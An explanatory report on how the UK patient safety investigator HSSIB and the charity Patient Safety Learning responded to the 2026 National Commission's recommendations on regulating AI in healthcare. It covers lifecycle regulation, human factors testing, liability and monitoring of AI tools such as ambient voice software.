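# How patient safety bodies responded to the UK commission on regulating AI in healthcare

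## The Commission's report and the two bodies that answered it

On 10 September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the National Commission) published 44 recommendations on how the United Kingdom should regulate artificial intelligence in healthcare. NHS staff already use AI to spot strokes and skin cancers and to write up consultations. Two patient safety organisations responded to the report. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), a public body that investigates risks to patients in England, issued a statement on the day of publication. The charity Patient Safety Learning published an article by its Chief Digital Officer, Clive Flashman, on 23 September.

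HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) is an official statement of fewer than 500 words, in which the interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, speaks for a public investigator. Public bodies rarely attack an official report on launch day, so HSSIB does not necessarily dislike a recommendation that Benneyworth doesn't mention. Flashman (2026) had thirteen days with the report and wrote *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* under his own name for a campaigning organisation. He was therefore freer to object, and some of the difference in tone between the two responses probably reflects this freedom rather than a difference of opinion.

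### Who set up the Commission, and what its advice is worth

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, launched the Commission on 26 September 2025. Its chair was Alastair Denniston, a hospital eye specialist and professor of regulatory science at the University of Birmingham. The deputy chair was Henrietta Hughes, a general practitioner who also holds the official post of Patient Safety Commissioner for England. She is easy to confuse with Helen Hughes, the chief executive of the charity Patient Safety Learning, who was not on the Commission. Helen Hughes launched the charity's networks on AI and patient safety in November 2025. *Patient safety is the missing piece in the AI conversation* (Hughes, 2026) introduces these networks.

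The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* lists twelve members, including Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a health policy think tank; Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge; the legal scholar Richard Susskind; and two Americans, one from a hospital group and one from an industry coalition on health AI. None of the members is from HSSIB or the charity Patient Safety Learning, but the charity answered the Commission's call for evidence and published a summary of its response (Patient Safety Learning, 2026).

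The Commission was not created by an Act of Parliament, and neither the MHRA nor the government had a duty to follow its advice. But the advice had political weight. When the Commission was launched, the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, promised in the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI* that the agency would act on whatever the Commission recommended. On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Acceptance does not change the law, and ministers would still have to legislate to amend the UK Medical Devices Regulations.

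The MHRA describes the Commission as independent, and most of its members work elsewhere. But the agency hosted the group and supplied its secretariat, and Denniston chaired it "on behalf of the MHRA", according to the MHRA's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare information and questions*. Tallon chaired one of the four working groups, the one for government departments, according to the British Orthopaedic Association's page *Reference Materials and NICE*. The trade press article *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) credits the agency in its headline with advice that is mostly addressed to it. None of this is evidence that the MHRA steered the conclusions, but the group recommended stronger powers for the regulator that set it up and housed it, which is a reason to want the opinion of outside safety bodies.

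The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports more than 12,000 contributors to the Commission's evidence, including patients, clinicians and developers. The Health Foundation also ran workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, who made accuracy their top priority and treated human oversight as a condition of using AI. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news report, cites earlier research by the Commission that measured opinions of the existing rules rather than harm. In that research, 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and 65 percent wanted more done to monitor products after they reach the market.

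### Why AI strains rules built for static devices

In law, a medical device is a product, which can be software, with a medical purpose. The MHRA regulates those that rely on AI as AI-enabled medical devices. The regulations grew up around physical objects such as infusion pumps, which leave the factory in a fixed form, so an assessor who tests one pump learns a good deal about the next thousand. According to HTN, the Commission complained that the current approach mostly suits products that stay much the same and so can be judged reliably from one assessment.

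AI products depart from this in two ways. They change after approval, when a manufacturer retrains the model or swaps in a newer one that the assessor has not judged. Performance can also decline when the software stays the same, because the patients, the scanners or the way staff record information have changed. Haris Shuaib, whose company Newton's Tree monitors AI in live NHS use, said in the MHRA press release that performance can change once a system is in routine use. Shuaib has a commercial interest in monitoring, but his company also sees these systems at work every day.

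Rules built around a single approval can let a decline in a model's performance go unnoticed and can also delay its repair. The Commission argues that models need regular updating to stay safe, and that the present framework "does not enable this best practice easily". It proposes that the MHRA authorise some changes in advance. A manufacturer might, for instance, set out what kinds of update it intends to make and how it will test each one, and then proceed without a fresh approval every time. How much this would improve safety depends on how well anyone can foresee the changes. That is hard for generative AI, which produces new text or images and can behave differently from one situation to the next.

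The other difference is between sites. A tool that looks for lung disease on chest X-rays may miss more cases in a hospital than it did in testing if its developers trained it on images from a different make of machine. Staff matter as much as equipment, because a nurse on a quiet ward may check every alert, while one on an overstretched ward may learn to dismiss them. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from a University of Cambridge initiative, turns this into a question for each hospital: "Is this system being used safely, here, by these people, for this purpose?" Someone in the hospital has to keep answering that question, because the manufacturer cannot answer it before the sale.

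In June 2026 Tallon told a parliamentary inquiry that AI will upset four assumptions on which medical regulation rests, the first being that products take many years to develop. A regulator with years to prepare for each new drug has time to examine it slowly and thoroughly before approving it. Software makers may revise a product several times a year, so the same examination could be out of date by the time it ends.

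### What the report recommends

The MHRA's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), has three chapters: "Proportionate lifecycle regulation", "System-wide responsibility and safe management", and "Trust, transparency and predictability".

Lifecycle regulation means following a product from design through use and updates to withdrawal, instead of judging it once. Most of this work is post-market surveillance, the collection and review of evidence about a product's safety and performance once it is in use. The Commission wants the MHRA to "continue to tailor" surveillance to a device's risks, benefits and uncertainties. This is milder than it may sound, because "continue" implies that the agency is already taking the right approach, and tailoring can mean lighter duties for simple products as well as heavier duties for doubtful ones. The Commission also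 proposes more regular reports on how devices perform, fines for manufacturers who break the law, and staged authorisation, under which a new product is first used under limits and supervision and gains wider permission as evidence comes in.

The Commission recommends that the MHRA introduce ways to identify AI-enabled devices in use, down to the version. This may matter to anyone investigating an incident. If a tool misses a tumour in March, the manufacturer updates it in April and a doctor discovers the mistake in June, an investigator without a record of the version might test the updated software, find nothing wrong and attribute the error to the doctor.

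The same chapter discusses products that hardly anyone currently checks. The regulations sort devices by risk, and for most products in the lowest class, Class I, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the rules and registers it. Many AI products have entered the market this way. The Commission found that this limits understanding of their risks and benefits to patients, and that some may need more scrutiny before deployment.

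In its second chapter, which covers the organisations around the product, the Commission proposes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital should record which of them controls each risk, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Health departments would build an AI readiness toolbox that a hospital could use to judge whether it has the governance and risk controls to use a given product safely. The Commission also asks the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together so that patients can obtain redress when their care falls below a reasonable standard.

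All of this assumes that hospitals have people to do the work. Transferring a risk to a hospital by contract does not reduce it if nobody there is monitoring it. Dixon, a member of the Commission, said in the MHRA press release that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

The third chapter covers the information available to patients and staff. The Commission asks health organisations across the UK to take a "proportionate, system-level approach" to telling patients when AI is used in their care. It also wants the public to be able to look up the safety record of a particular AI device, including adverse incidents, much as they can already look up reports of suspected side effects for a particular drug.

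Some of the recommendations are weakly worded. In the version that Robinson reproduces, the MHRA should "consider" regulating AI devices according to their function and should update the regulations "as necessary". A government that accepts a recommendation to consider something commits itself to very little, so its acceptance of all 44 is weaker evidence about the eventual rules than it might seem.

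The quality of a public safety record depends on the reports it receives, and two systems collect these in England. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme takes reports of suspected problems with medicines and medical devices from both patients and professionals. Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), an NHS service, records patient safety incidents of every kind, from falls to wrong doses. An AI error could belong in both systems, but a busy clinician might not report it to either. The Commission recommends improvements to the Yellow Card scheme.

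### The investigator and the charity

HSSIB's safety investigations examine how a system allowed harm or risk to arise. They aim to prevent a recurrence, not to settle who is liable. The Health and Care Act 2022 created HSSIB, and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) funds it. It is the only one of the two bodies with legal powers, including the power to require people to hand over evidence, but it does not license devices or fine their makers. DHSC's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* covered six organisations, including HSSIB and the Patient Safety Commissioner, and examined whether their functions overlapped or left gaps.

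Patient Safety Learning is a charity that campaigns for safer care and runs the hub, an online platform where staff and patients share what they know about safety. It has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a hospital's records or a manufacturer's test results, but it can publicly criticise both the regulator and the investigator. Its influence depends on argument and on access to decision-makers. At the Patient Safety Forum 2026, for example, Flashman sat on an expert panel with the MHRA's chief safety officer, Alison Cave, and Patient Safety Learning wrote up the discussion afterwards.

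Much of HSSIB's outlook comes from human factors, the study of how people, tools, tasks and workplaces interact, which is used to design work so that errors are less likely or less harmful. If a doctor had to check thirty computer-drafted letters at the end of a clinic, someone trained in human factors would ask about more than the doctor's care. They would also ask how long the checking takes, whether the screen shows where the software's confidence was low, and how carefully the last letters are checked when the clinic overruns.

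Those letters come from ambient voice technology, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note or letter. HSSIB has opened an investigation into its use in hospitals. The technology is spreading fast. Robinson reports a deal that will bring one company's product to 1,239 GP practices in the Midlands and to more than 70,000 clinicians in 15 NHS trusts. According to MHRA guidance that HTN quotes, some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices under the current framework. The Commission wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device. Until that definition changes, recommendations written for AI-enabled medical devices will not apply to these products, and a hospital that buys one has to work out for itself how to use it safely.

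## How the Health Services Safety Investigations Body judged the recommendations

Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, opposed none of the 44 recommendations and did not say the Commission had left anything out. She spoke most warmly about human factors, particularly a recommendation that the MHRA guide manufacturers on designing and testing their products around the people who will use them.

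### Information, responsibility and accountability

HSSIB agreed with the Commission that patients and healthcare professionals must have "clear, accessible and transparent information" about how the NHS uses AI and how it will keep that use safe. A hospital would have to do more to explain the safeguards than the use. A waiting-room poster could tell patients that software reads their scans without saying whether a radiologist also reads them, or who would notice if the software got worse. Benneyworth's "must" is also firmer than the Commission's request for a "proportionate" approach to telling patients, which a hospital could take as permission to say nothing about software that sorts referral letters. She presented her point as agreement, so she may not have seen a difference.

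Benneyworth also wants patients and staff to influence the governance of AI, "by having easy routes to raise concerns and share their experiences". This is a modest kind of influence, because a patient who reports a wrong letter gives the hospital information but gets no say in whether it keeps the software. The Commission's chair and deputy chair wrote in the foreword to the report, which the MHRA published, that people want their concerns "heard and acted upon", which is a higher standard than making concerns easy to raise. The MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), published when the government accepted the recommendations, mentions both opportunities to raise concerns and a say in how healthcare uses AI.

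Benneyworth called the focus on lifecycle regulation and shared responsibility "particularly important". She gave little reason for the first, but on the second she argued that no single organisation can understand and manage the safety implications of AI. She said those who have to work together include developers, healthcare providers, regulators, policymakers and healthcare professionals. In a hypothetical case, software that ranks referrals by urgency might tend to place older patients too low. A hospital may see two or three odd cases and dismiss them. The developer could find the pattern across forty hospitals, but only if the hospitals report their cases, and the regulator can make the developer correct it.

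When responsibility is shared, there is a danger that each party will blame the others after an accident. Benneyworth welcomed the Commission's recognition that the framework needs "clear lines of accountability, meaningful oversight and a commitment to learning". HSSIB does not assign blame, so by accountability she probably meant that each organisation should know its job before anything goes wrong. The contracts the Commission wants between manufacturers and hospitals would be one way to write those jobs down.

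She did not say what a commitment to learning would require. In the referral example, a correction made after a mistake in one hospital would at least have to reach the other thirty-nine.

### What human factors testing involves

HSSIB said the Commission had recommended MHRA guidance to help manufacturers build human factors into the development, design and testing of software and AI-enabled devices. HTN's summary of the Commission's report lists the matching theme, "user-centred design and transparency for device users", among the proposals on trust and transparency.

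The MHRA already publishes guidance of this kind. Its 35-page *Human factors and usability engineering* (2021) treats usability as something a manufacturer works on through repeated rounds of design, testing and validation, and continues to monitor after the product is on sale. According to the web page that introduces it, *Guidance on applying human factors to medical devices*, the document is mainly for manufacturers of every class of device and for the approved bodies that check devices before sale.

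The manufacturer first describes who will use the product, where, and what else they will be doing at the time. It then lists the mistakes a user could make and how badly each could hurt a patient. Next, in formative tests, a few users try early versions and the designers fix whatever confuses them. Finally, in summative tests, people like the eventual users carry out realistic tasks with the finished product, without help from the designers, and the manufacturer records whether they can do so safely.

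The 2021 guidance has two weaknesses for AI. First, it "does not represent a compliance requirement", so a manufacturer may show in another way that its product is safe to use. Second, it applies to new products and to changes in the user interface of existing ones, so it arguably does not cover a model that is retrained without changing the interface. The retrained model may still make different mistakes, which users have not learned to look for. New guidance on AI could close that gap by recommending fresh user testing when a model's typical errors change.

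### A wrong letter that reads well

Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor that she stopped taking apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, after a serious bleed in March. Software turns the conversation into a draft letter to her GP, which includes the sentence "She continues on apixaban following a bleed in March." The sentence is grammatical and clinically plausible, and it names the right drug and month. The doctor is running twenty-five minutes late, so he reads the letter quickly and approves it, and the GP renews the prescription.

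This sentence has no spelling mistake or garbled drug name to catch the doctor's eye. The last fifty drafts were fine, so the doctor has learned to expect the same of this one. The doctor's memory is not much help either, because patients have started to blur together by the end of a long clinic, and a confidently worded account can easily replace a vague recollection.

A hypothetical example shows how much the setting matters. If one draft letter in a hundred contains a dangerous mistake and doctors catch nine in ten of these when they have time, one letter in a thousand goes out with one. If they catch only six in ten when they are running late, four in a thousand do. A laboratory test of the software's accuracy would give the same score in both cases, because the software is identical.

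A human factors test would measure the doctors and the software together. The manufacturer could run a mock clinic with actors as patients, plant errors in some of the drafts, interrupt the doctors at a realistic rate and count how many planted errors they approve. It could then repeat the clinic with a different screen, perhaps one that lists each medication change separately for the doctor to confirm. A warning on every line would probably fail such a test, because people soon click through warnings that are usually wrong.

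The screen could also help the doctor check a doubtful sentence. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report*, from the agency's programme for trying out AI devices under supervision, distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a model behaves across all its outputs, from local explanations, which suit clinicians better. In the apixaban letter, the sentence could link to the moment in the recording when the patient talked about the drug, which would be close to a local explanation. Using the link would take the doctor a few seconds, which may still be too long after a difficult afternoon.

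Suppliers often present the clinician's approval as the safeguard. Satya Raghuvanshi, vice-president of clinical at the software company Accurx, said in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* that clinicians review and sign off every note from its product before it enters the record. The company also reviews a random sample of notes each month. Such an audit is good at finding common faults, such as a tendency to drop the word "not", but poor at finding rare ones. If four letters in a thousand were dangerously wrong and reviewers read fifty a month, they would see at least one of the dangerous letters in fewer than one month in five. They would also need the recording to recognise the error, because nothing in the apixaban letter itself looks wrong.

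Guidance for manufacturers would cover only part of this problem. A manufacturer can improve the screen, but it cannot lengthen appointments or hire another doctor. A hospital that buys the software to fit more patients into each clinic may use up the time its doctors need for checking. Benneyworth's point about shared responsibility therefore applies to human factors too. If letter-writing software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, guidance for device manufacturers might not apply to the company that makes it, so the hospital may have to do the user testing itself.

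### What earlier investigations asked for

Investigators keep finding accidents in which a device worked as designed but a competent person used it wrongly. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) replaced the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) in 2023, and its website includes recommendations from both.

One HSIB investigation concerned vascular grafts, the tubes that surgeons implant to join an artery to a vein so that a dialysis machine can draw blood and return it. The danger was that staff would select the wrong graft and a surgeon would insert it. Approved bodies already checked that manufacturers met the packaging standards, but packaging can meet a standard and still be easy to confuse with similar packaging in an operating theatre. In HSSIB's *The selection and insertion of vascular grafts in haemodialysis patients*, HSIB recommended that these checks also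 take account of usability and the context in which staff use the device. The MHRA agreed that the risk would fall if manufacturers considered human factors.

HSSIB also investigated portable oxygen cylinders. Many of these require staff to open a valve and set a flow rate, and if they set the flow with the valve shut, the patient gets no oxygen. *Design and safe use of portable oxygen systems* contains two recommendations to the MHRA that bear directly on the Commission's proposal. In the first, HSSIB asked the agency to evaluate how manufacturers and notified bodies, which check devices before sale, used its human factors guidance, and if necessary to change the guidance or find "other mechanisms" to improve matters. HSSIB evidently doubted that publishing guidance was enough.

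Their other, stricter recommendation was that the MHRA should require oxygen manufacturers to submit evidence of summative testing of the complete product before it grants them a licence. Testing the complete product is important because people who can operate a valve on a workbench may be unable to do so once it is attached to a cylinder. The equivalent for the letter-writing software would be to test the model, the screen and the hospital's record system together, since the doctor has to use all of them at once.

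The recommendation that Benneyworth welcomed in 2026 was for guidance, which is milder than the compulsory evidence from manufacturers that the oxygen investigators wanted. She did not say that guidance would be sufficient. HSSIB's record suggests that it may still want manufacturers of AI to submit test results, although she did not ask for them in the 2026 statement.

HSSIB has also investigated a digital system that is now routine in general practice. Many GP surgeries ask patients to describe their problem through an online consultation tool, and staff then decide who needs to be seen and how soon. The tool can work perfectly and still be dangerous, for example if a patient reports a tight chest in the evening and nobody reads the message until morning. HSSIB's *NHS England*, a page of recommendations to the body that runs the health service, recommends an evaluation of the risks these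 tools pose to patient safety. HSSIB wanted the evaluation to draw on its own findings, recent research and the experiences of general practices, and to lead to action. Patients were already using the tools by then, which gives HSSIB good reason to want user testing before new products go on sale.

### Why HSSIB said no more

Benneyworth came closest to expressing a reservation when she called ambient voice technology an example of AI "accelerating but patient safety implications not fully understood". She did not connect this to any weakness in the Commission's proposals.

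Other public bodies were just as polite that day. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, welcomed the report and pointed to its own new guidance on liability for AI. The Health Research Authority, which oversees health research, also welcomed the report, but repeated its feedback to the Commission that people need greater clarity about when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). Since a public body could gently raise a difficulty on publication day, convention alone does not quite explain why HSSIB raised none.

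HSSIB had just opened an investigation into ambient voice technology, which is probably why Benneyworth did not say in September which rules were inadequate. HSSIB said it would consider the Commission's recommendations during the investigation. If Benneyworth had already named inadequate rules, hospitals and suppliers could later have complained that the investigators had made up their minds before collecting the evidence.

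HSSIB also had reasons to be tactful, because it has to work with the organisations it would have been criticising. It cannot force the MHRA to adopt a safety recommendation, so it depends on the agency being willing to listen, as it was over vascular grafts. The Department of Health and Social Care, which funds HSSIB, had also recently reviewed HSSIB's role. These reasons would apply to almost any statement HSSIB makes about the regulator, and there is no evidence that they changed this one.

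Readers cannot infer Benneyworth's views from what she left out. She did not mention staged authorisation, for instance. Someone worried that a technology is spreading faster than knowledge of its risks might dislike using products before the evidence is complete. They might equally support staged authorisation, because hospitals might otherwise adopt the same products with no limits or supervision. Or she may have left it out because she had little space and chose to focus on human factors.

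## How Patient Safety Learning judged the recommendations

Clive Flashman's article begins with a proposal that Rosie Benneyworth had not mentioned. His summary lists staged authorisation, fines for manufacturers and "a rebalancing of evidence towards the post-market phase" among the Commission's recommendations, without judging them. The charity tagged the article LFPSE, after the NHS service for recording incidents, so he probably also discusses how staff report harm. The account below uses nothing else from his article and takes the charity's views from its other publications.

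Flashman had helped to write about two of these ideas a year earlier. On 7 October 2025, people from healthcare, academia, law and industry discussed AI and patient safety during a roundtable at the Healthcare Excellence Through Technology event. Flashman wrote the report on the discussion with Grayson Katzenbach, who attended. They recommended that developers and healthcare providers introduce products in stages, with "real-world evaluations before large-scale deployment", and that regulators set monitoring requirements for AI already in use. They were summarising a discussion, so their report is weaker evidence of Flashman's own opinions than an article under his name alone.

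The roundtable's priorities favour rewards and do not include fines. Funders would tie incentives for innovation to evidence that a product is safe and useful and that the health service is ready for it. These incentives can influence a company before it sells anything. Fines punish companies that have already broken the law, but they can also reach companies that do not want grants.

"Rebalancing" evidence could mean that a regulator keeps its present tests before sale and demands more evidence afterwards, or that it accepts less evidence before sale in exchange for more later. Katzenbach and Flashman asked for more monitoring but did not propose any less testing. HTN reports that 61 percent of respondents in the Commission's research thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, so they would presumably object to less testing before sale.

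### What the charity had asked for

Patient Safety Learning (2026) published a summary of its formal response to the Commission's call for evidence on 5 February, seven months before the Commission reported. The call ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 761 responses, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). With so many respondents, a recommendation that matches one of the charity's requests does not show that the charity persuaded the Commission.

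Patient Safety Learning's broadest request was for a "systems approach", in which the NHS considers patient safety from the moment it buys, designs and configures an AI product. It also asked for a significant update of the regulations. The Commission agreed with both requests in principle, concluding that regulation should cover products throughout their life cycle and involve the whole health system.

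The charity's narrower requests are easier to compare with the recommendations. The verdicts below are this report's own, not Flashman's or the charity's, and rest mostly on HTN's account of the Commission's report. A news summary can leave out recommendations, so if HTN doesn't mention a request, that is only weak evidence that the Commission ignored it.

### Before a product reaches patients

The charity wanted a single "front door" for AI medical devices, a standard process that would bring together the MHRA, NHS England and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. At present a developer may satisfy the MHRA's rules and then have to make separate cases to NICE and the NHS. This slows the developer down and can also be bad for patients, because each body may assume that another has examined a difficult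 risk.

According to HTN, the Commission recommended better ways of deciding whether a product is a medical device and how risky it is, along with "predictable mechanisms" for talking to regulators early. These would make the existing entry points easier to find, but HTN reports no plan to replace them with a single one. The Commission therefore seems to have only partly met the request for a single entry point. One drawback of a single entry point is that hospitals might treat national approval as proof that a product is safe on their own wards.

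The charity had more success with sandboxes, which are controlled settings where developers can test a product safely. It asked for more sandboxes and testbeds so that developers could gather evidence under the MHRA's supervision, using NHS data and ways of working. The Commission met this request by recommending wider use of sandboxes. On the day the government accepted the recommendations, the MHRA opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its own sandbox programme (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026). That phase will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing devices safely throughout their lives.

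Patient Safety Learning's request for evidence from the real world is in some tension with its definition of a sandbox as a place to experiment "without affecting real individuals or sensitive data". A test that affects no real patient cannot fully show how software behaves in an overrunning clinic. Testbeds inside working hospitals might, but they can affect patients, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

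The charity suggested feeding the results of these tests into clinical safety cases. A clinical safety case is a document setting out the argument and evidence that a digital system is safe to use in healthcare. Manufacturers and healthcare providers both have to complete one. In the earlier example of letter-writing software, a sandbox test might show that doctors approve more wrong drafts when they are running late. The hospital could then record that hazard in its safety case, along with its plan for addressing it, such as setting aside ten minutes at the end of each clinic for checking.

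The Commission's closest proposal to this request is the AI readiness toolbox, through which hospitals would share their risk controls and, in return, see what others have tried. Like a safety case, the toolbox would make a hospital think about local hazards in advance. But HTN mentions no formal link between sandbox results and safety cases, so the Commission at most partly met the request.

On inequality, the charity asked for steps to ensure that AI training data represents the people the AI will serve, particularly groups that equality law protects. The Commission treats health equity as a critical aspect of safety and performance. In the foreword to its report, which the MHRA published, the chair and deputy chair write that they considered how every recommendation would affect everyone, not just the majority. As a statement of principle, this goes further than the charity asked.

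Whether it helps patients will depend on how manufacturers report their results. If a tool detects 96 percent of skin cancers in most patients but only 70 percent in a group that makes up one patient in twenty-five, its overall rate is still about 95 percent. A hospital that saw only this figure would have no reason to suspect a problem. Katzenbach and Flashman had wanted developers to publish evidence on how representative their data is and how their models perform. HTN does not say whether the Commission's more regular performance reports would break results down by group.

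The charity also asked for more attention to cybersecurity, because an attack can harm patients as well as expose their records. If criminals locked a hospital out of the software that ranks its scans by urgency, a patient with a bleed on the brain might wait behind routine cases. HTN reports no recommendation on cybersecurity, so the Commission appears not to have met this request. Other rules on data and computer systems may cover some of the risk.

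### After the sale

Patient Safety Learning argued that AI may need a different kind of post-market surveillance. A system might work well at one site but fail at a more complex one, or its role and risks might change over time, so the charity thought regulators might have to evaluate AI for much longer than other devices. The Commission's emphasis on lifecycle regulation matches this view closely.

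The Commission has partly met Patient Safety Learning's request on reassessment, but the two may disagree about updates. The charity suggested that tools may need reassessment after "significant version upgrades or model changes". The Commission wants the MHRA to authorise some changes in advance, so that manufacturers can update their models promptly. These positions are compatible if advance permission covers only small changes, or if someone other than the manufacturer examines the test results after a large one, but they conflict if a company could replace the language model behind its product and rely on a plan the MHRA approved eighteen months earlier. The charity did not define "significant", so it is unclear which updates it thinks may need reassessment.

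The charity also wanted continuous monitoring to become normal, with automated dashboards and audits that would detect problems and, where necessary, trigger a review by the regulator. The Commission again met the request in part. According to HTN, it recommended more regular performance reports and processes for manufacturers to report declining performance and new risks. This gives the MHRA more information but relies on manufacturers to notice and admit problems. The charity's proposal would rely less on their goodwill, because a measurement could trigger a review.

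A dashboard can show that a figure has changed without showing why, a weakness the charity did not discuss in its summary. For example, doctors might correct 20 percent of the drafts from letter-writing software in January but only 8 percent by June. The software may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped reading carefully. Auditors could find out which by comparing a sample of approved letters with the recordings, so it was sensible of the charity to ask for audits as well as dashboards.

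A dashboard also cannot show what a patient notices at home, and the charity asked how post-market surveillance would include patients' experiences. It wanted regulators to help hospitals and manufacturers share information about incidents. The Commission recommended better information sharing and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, which is open to patients. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but it depends on patients knowing that AI was involved in their care. A patient whose letter names the wrong drug, for example, may complain to their GP without learning that software wrote the letter.

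Katzenbach and Flashman went further than the charity's later submission on what should happen after an incident. They wanted to extend the principles of the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which guides how NHS organisations respond to incidents and learn from them, to digital and AI systems. Developers and healthcare providers would share responsibility for learning from harm and near misses. Involving the developer makes practical sense because it may hold the only record of what the software did, but it also has an interest in finding that the doctor was careless. Neither the roundtable's list of priorities nor the charity's summary of its submission gives HSSIB a specific role in this learning.

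### Software outside the rules

Some new tools could affect patients' safety without meeting the legal definition of a medical device, and the charity asked, "Who regulates these?" The Commission responded by proposing to update the definition so that companies and hospitals can tell more easily which products it covers.

The Commission has met the charity's request in part. A clearer boundary will help when a product's status is unclear, and a broader one would bring more products under the MHRA. But the charity was asking about software outside the boundary, and there will be some wherever the boundary lies. For ambient voice products that it does not regulate as devices, the MHRA advises users, in guidance quoted by HTN, to "carefully consider what information and practices are needed" for safe deployment. This makes the hospital responsible without giving it any of the regulator's powers.

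In its submission, the charity began to offer a better answer by asking the authorities to consider AI in their review of two NHS clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160. These set requirements for how manufacturers of health IT systems, and the organisations that use them, assess and manage clinical risks. They cover more health IT than device law does, so they could oblige a company that sells letter-writing software to identify its hazards even if the MHRA never regulates it. The standards would still fall short of regulation as a medical device, because a company can document a hazard thoroughly without controlling it well. HTN does not report what the Commission recommended about them.

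Patient Safety Learning also asked how the public would get guidance on using AI by themselves. A man with chest pain, for example, might ask a chatbot whether he needs an ambulance before any doctor or hospital is involved. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals could not protect him. The Commission's proposals on telling patients about AI concern its use in their care, and HTN reports nothing about advice from AI at home. Judging by HTN's report, the Commission did not meet this request.

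### Who answers for harm

Patient Safety Learning and the Commission both want organisations to share responsibility for safety throughout a product's life, so the Commission met the charity's request. The one small difference is that the charity listed patients alongside national bodies, healthcare providers, professionals and industry, while the Commission's model, as HTN describes it, does not include them. The charity was probably thinking of what patients can contribute, since it also wants their experiences to inform monitoring. But patients don't control which software a hospital buys, and it would be unfair to expect them to catch the software's mistakes.

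The charity said there was "significant ambiguity" about who would be liable when AI contributes to harm, and few test cases to settle it. In the apixaban example, suppose the GP renews the prescription and the patient has a second serious bleed. Her lawyer could blame the software company, the hospital that shortened its appointments, the doctor who approved the letter or the GP who relied on it. A court might divide the blame among several of them, but the patient could wait years for a decision.

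The charity asked the Department of Health and Social Care and the MHRA to lead the work, which it wanted to cover all four nations of the UK. They would bring together NHS Resolution, professional regulators such as the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, and system regulators such as the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers in England. The charity did not name HSSIB, which does not settle liability.

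The Commission's recommendation on redress is very similar and gives the same department the job of convening. However, redress and liability are different problems. A compensation scheme could pay the patient promptly without deciding who was at fault, but the doctor might still face a complaint to the GMC. The Commission's proposed contracts would help settle matters between the hospital and the manufacturer, but the doctor is not a party to them. The Commission has therefore met part of the request, probably the part that is more urgent for patients.

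The charity connected liability to training. It argued that a tool that is safe when used by a well-trained professional could be dangerous without training and support, and that staff without digital literacy might rely on AI too much. It is hard to blame a doctor for trusting software if nobody taught her when it tends to be wrong. Katzenbach and Flashman had been more specific, wanting education and professional bodies to define the core skills and healthcare organisations to teach staff about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily.

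The Commission wants its framework to support workforce capability, and the MHRA's overview of the recommendations mentions stronger training for healthcare professionals. This broadly meets the charity's request. But training has limits, because a doctor who understands automation bias still needs time to read the letter.

### The concerns that lasted

On 10 November 2026, five weeks after the government accepted the recommendations, the charity's chief executive, Helen Hughes, wrote that AI was arriving in health and care "faster than the guidance and assurance around it". She was evidently still concerned, which is reasonable because hospitals were already using tools that the promised rules did not yet cover.

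She was repeating a worry that Katzenbach and Flashman had raised earlier. They had written that patient safety should remain "the rate-limiting factor in AI adoption", meaning that the NHS should adopt AI no faster than it can do so safely. They preferred careful introduction to rapid expansion driven by market or policy pressure. The Commission's brief was more hopeful. The MHRA's *Summary minutes* of its third meeting, in December 2025, record the ambition for Great Britain to be "the fastest and safest place to regulate AI". A regulator can work faster without reducing safety by removing pointless delay, but when speed and safety conflict, the roundtable's report puts safety first.

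The Commission did adopt something like this principle for new products. Under staged authorisation, early use could be in partnership with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, so an unprepared hospital would have to wait. This is close to what Katzenbach and Flashman wanted when they asked policymakers and funders to consider readiness. Staged authorisation would not slow the adoption of software that is already on sale or needs no authorisation.

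Hughes also said AI turns up in almost any NHS organisation, sometimes as a pilot "that someone is quietly running on their own initiative". The recommendations may struggle to address this informal use. A consultant who pastes clinic notes into a chatbot has signed no contract with a manufacturer and has probably not consulted a readiness toolbox, and the hospital cannot monitor a tool it does not know about. Strict rules might make this worse if staff respond by hiding what they use.

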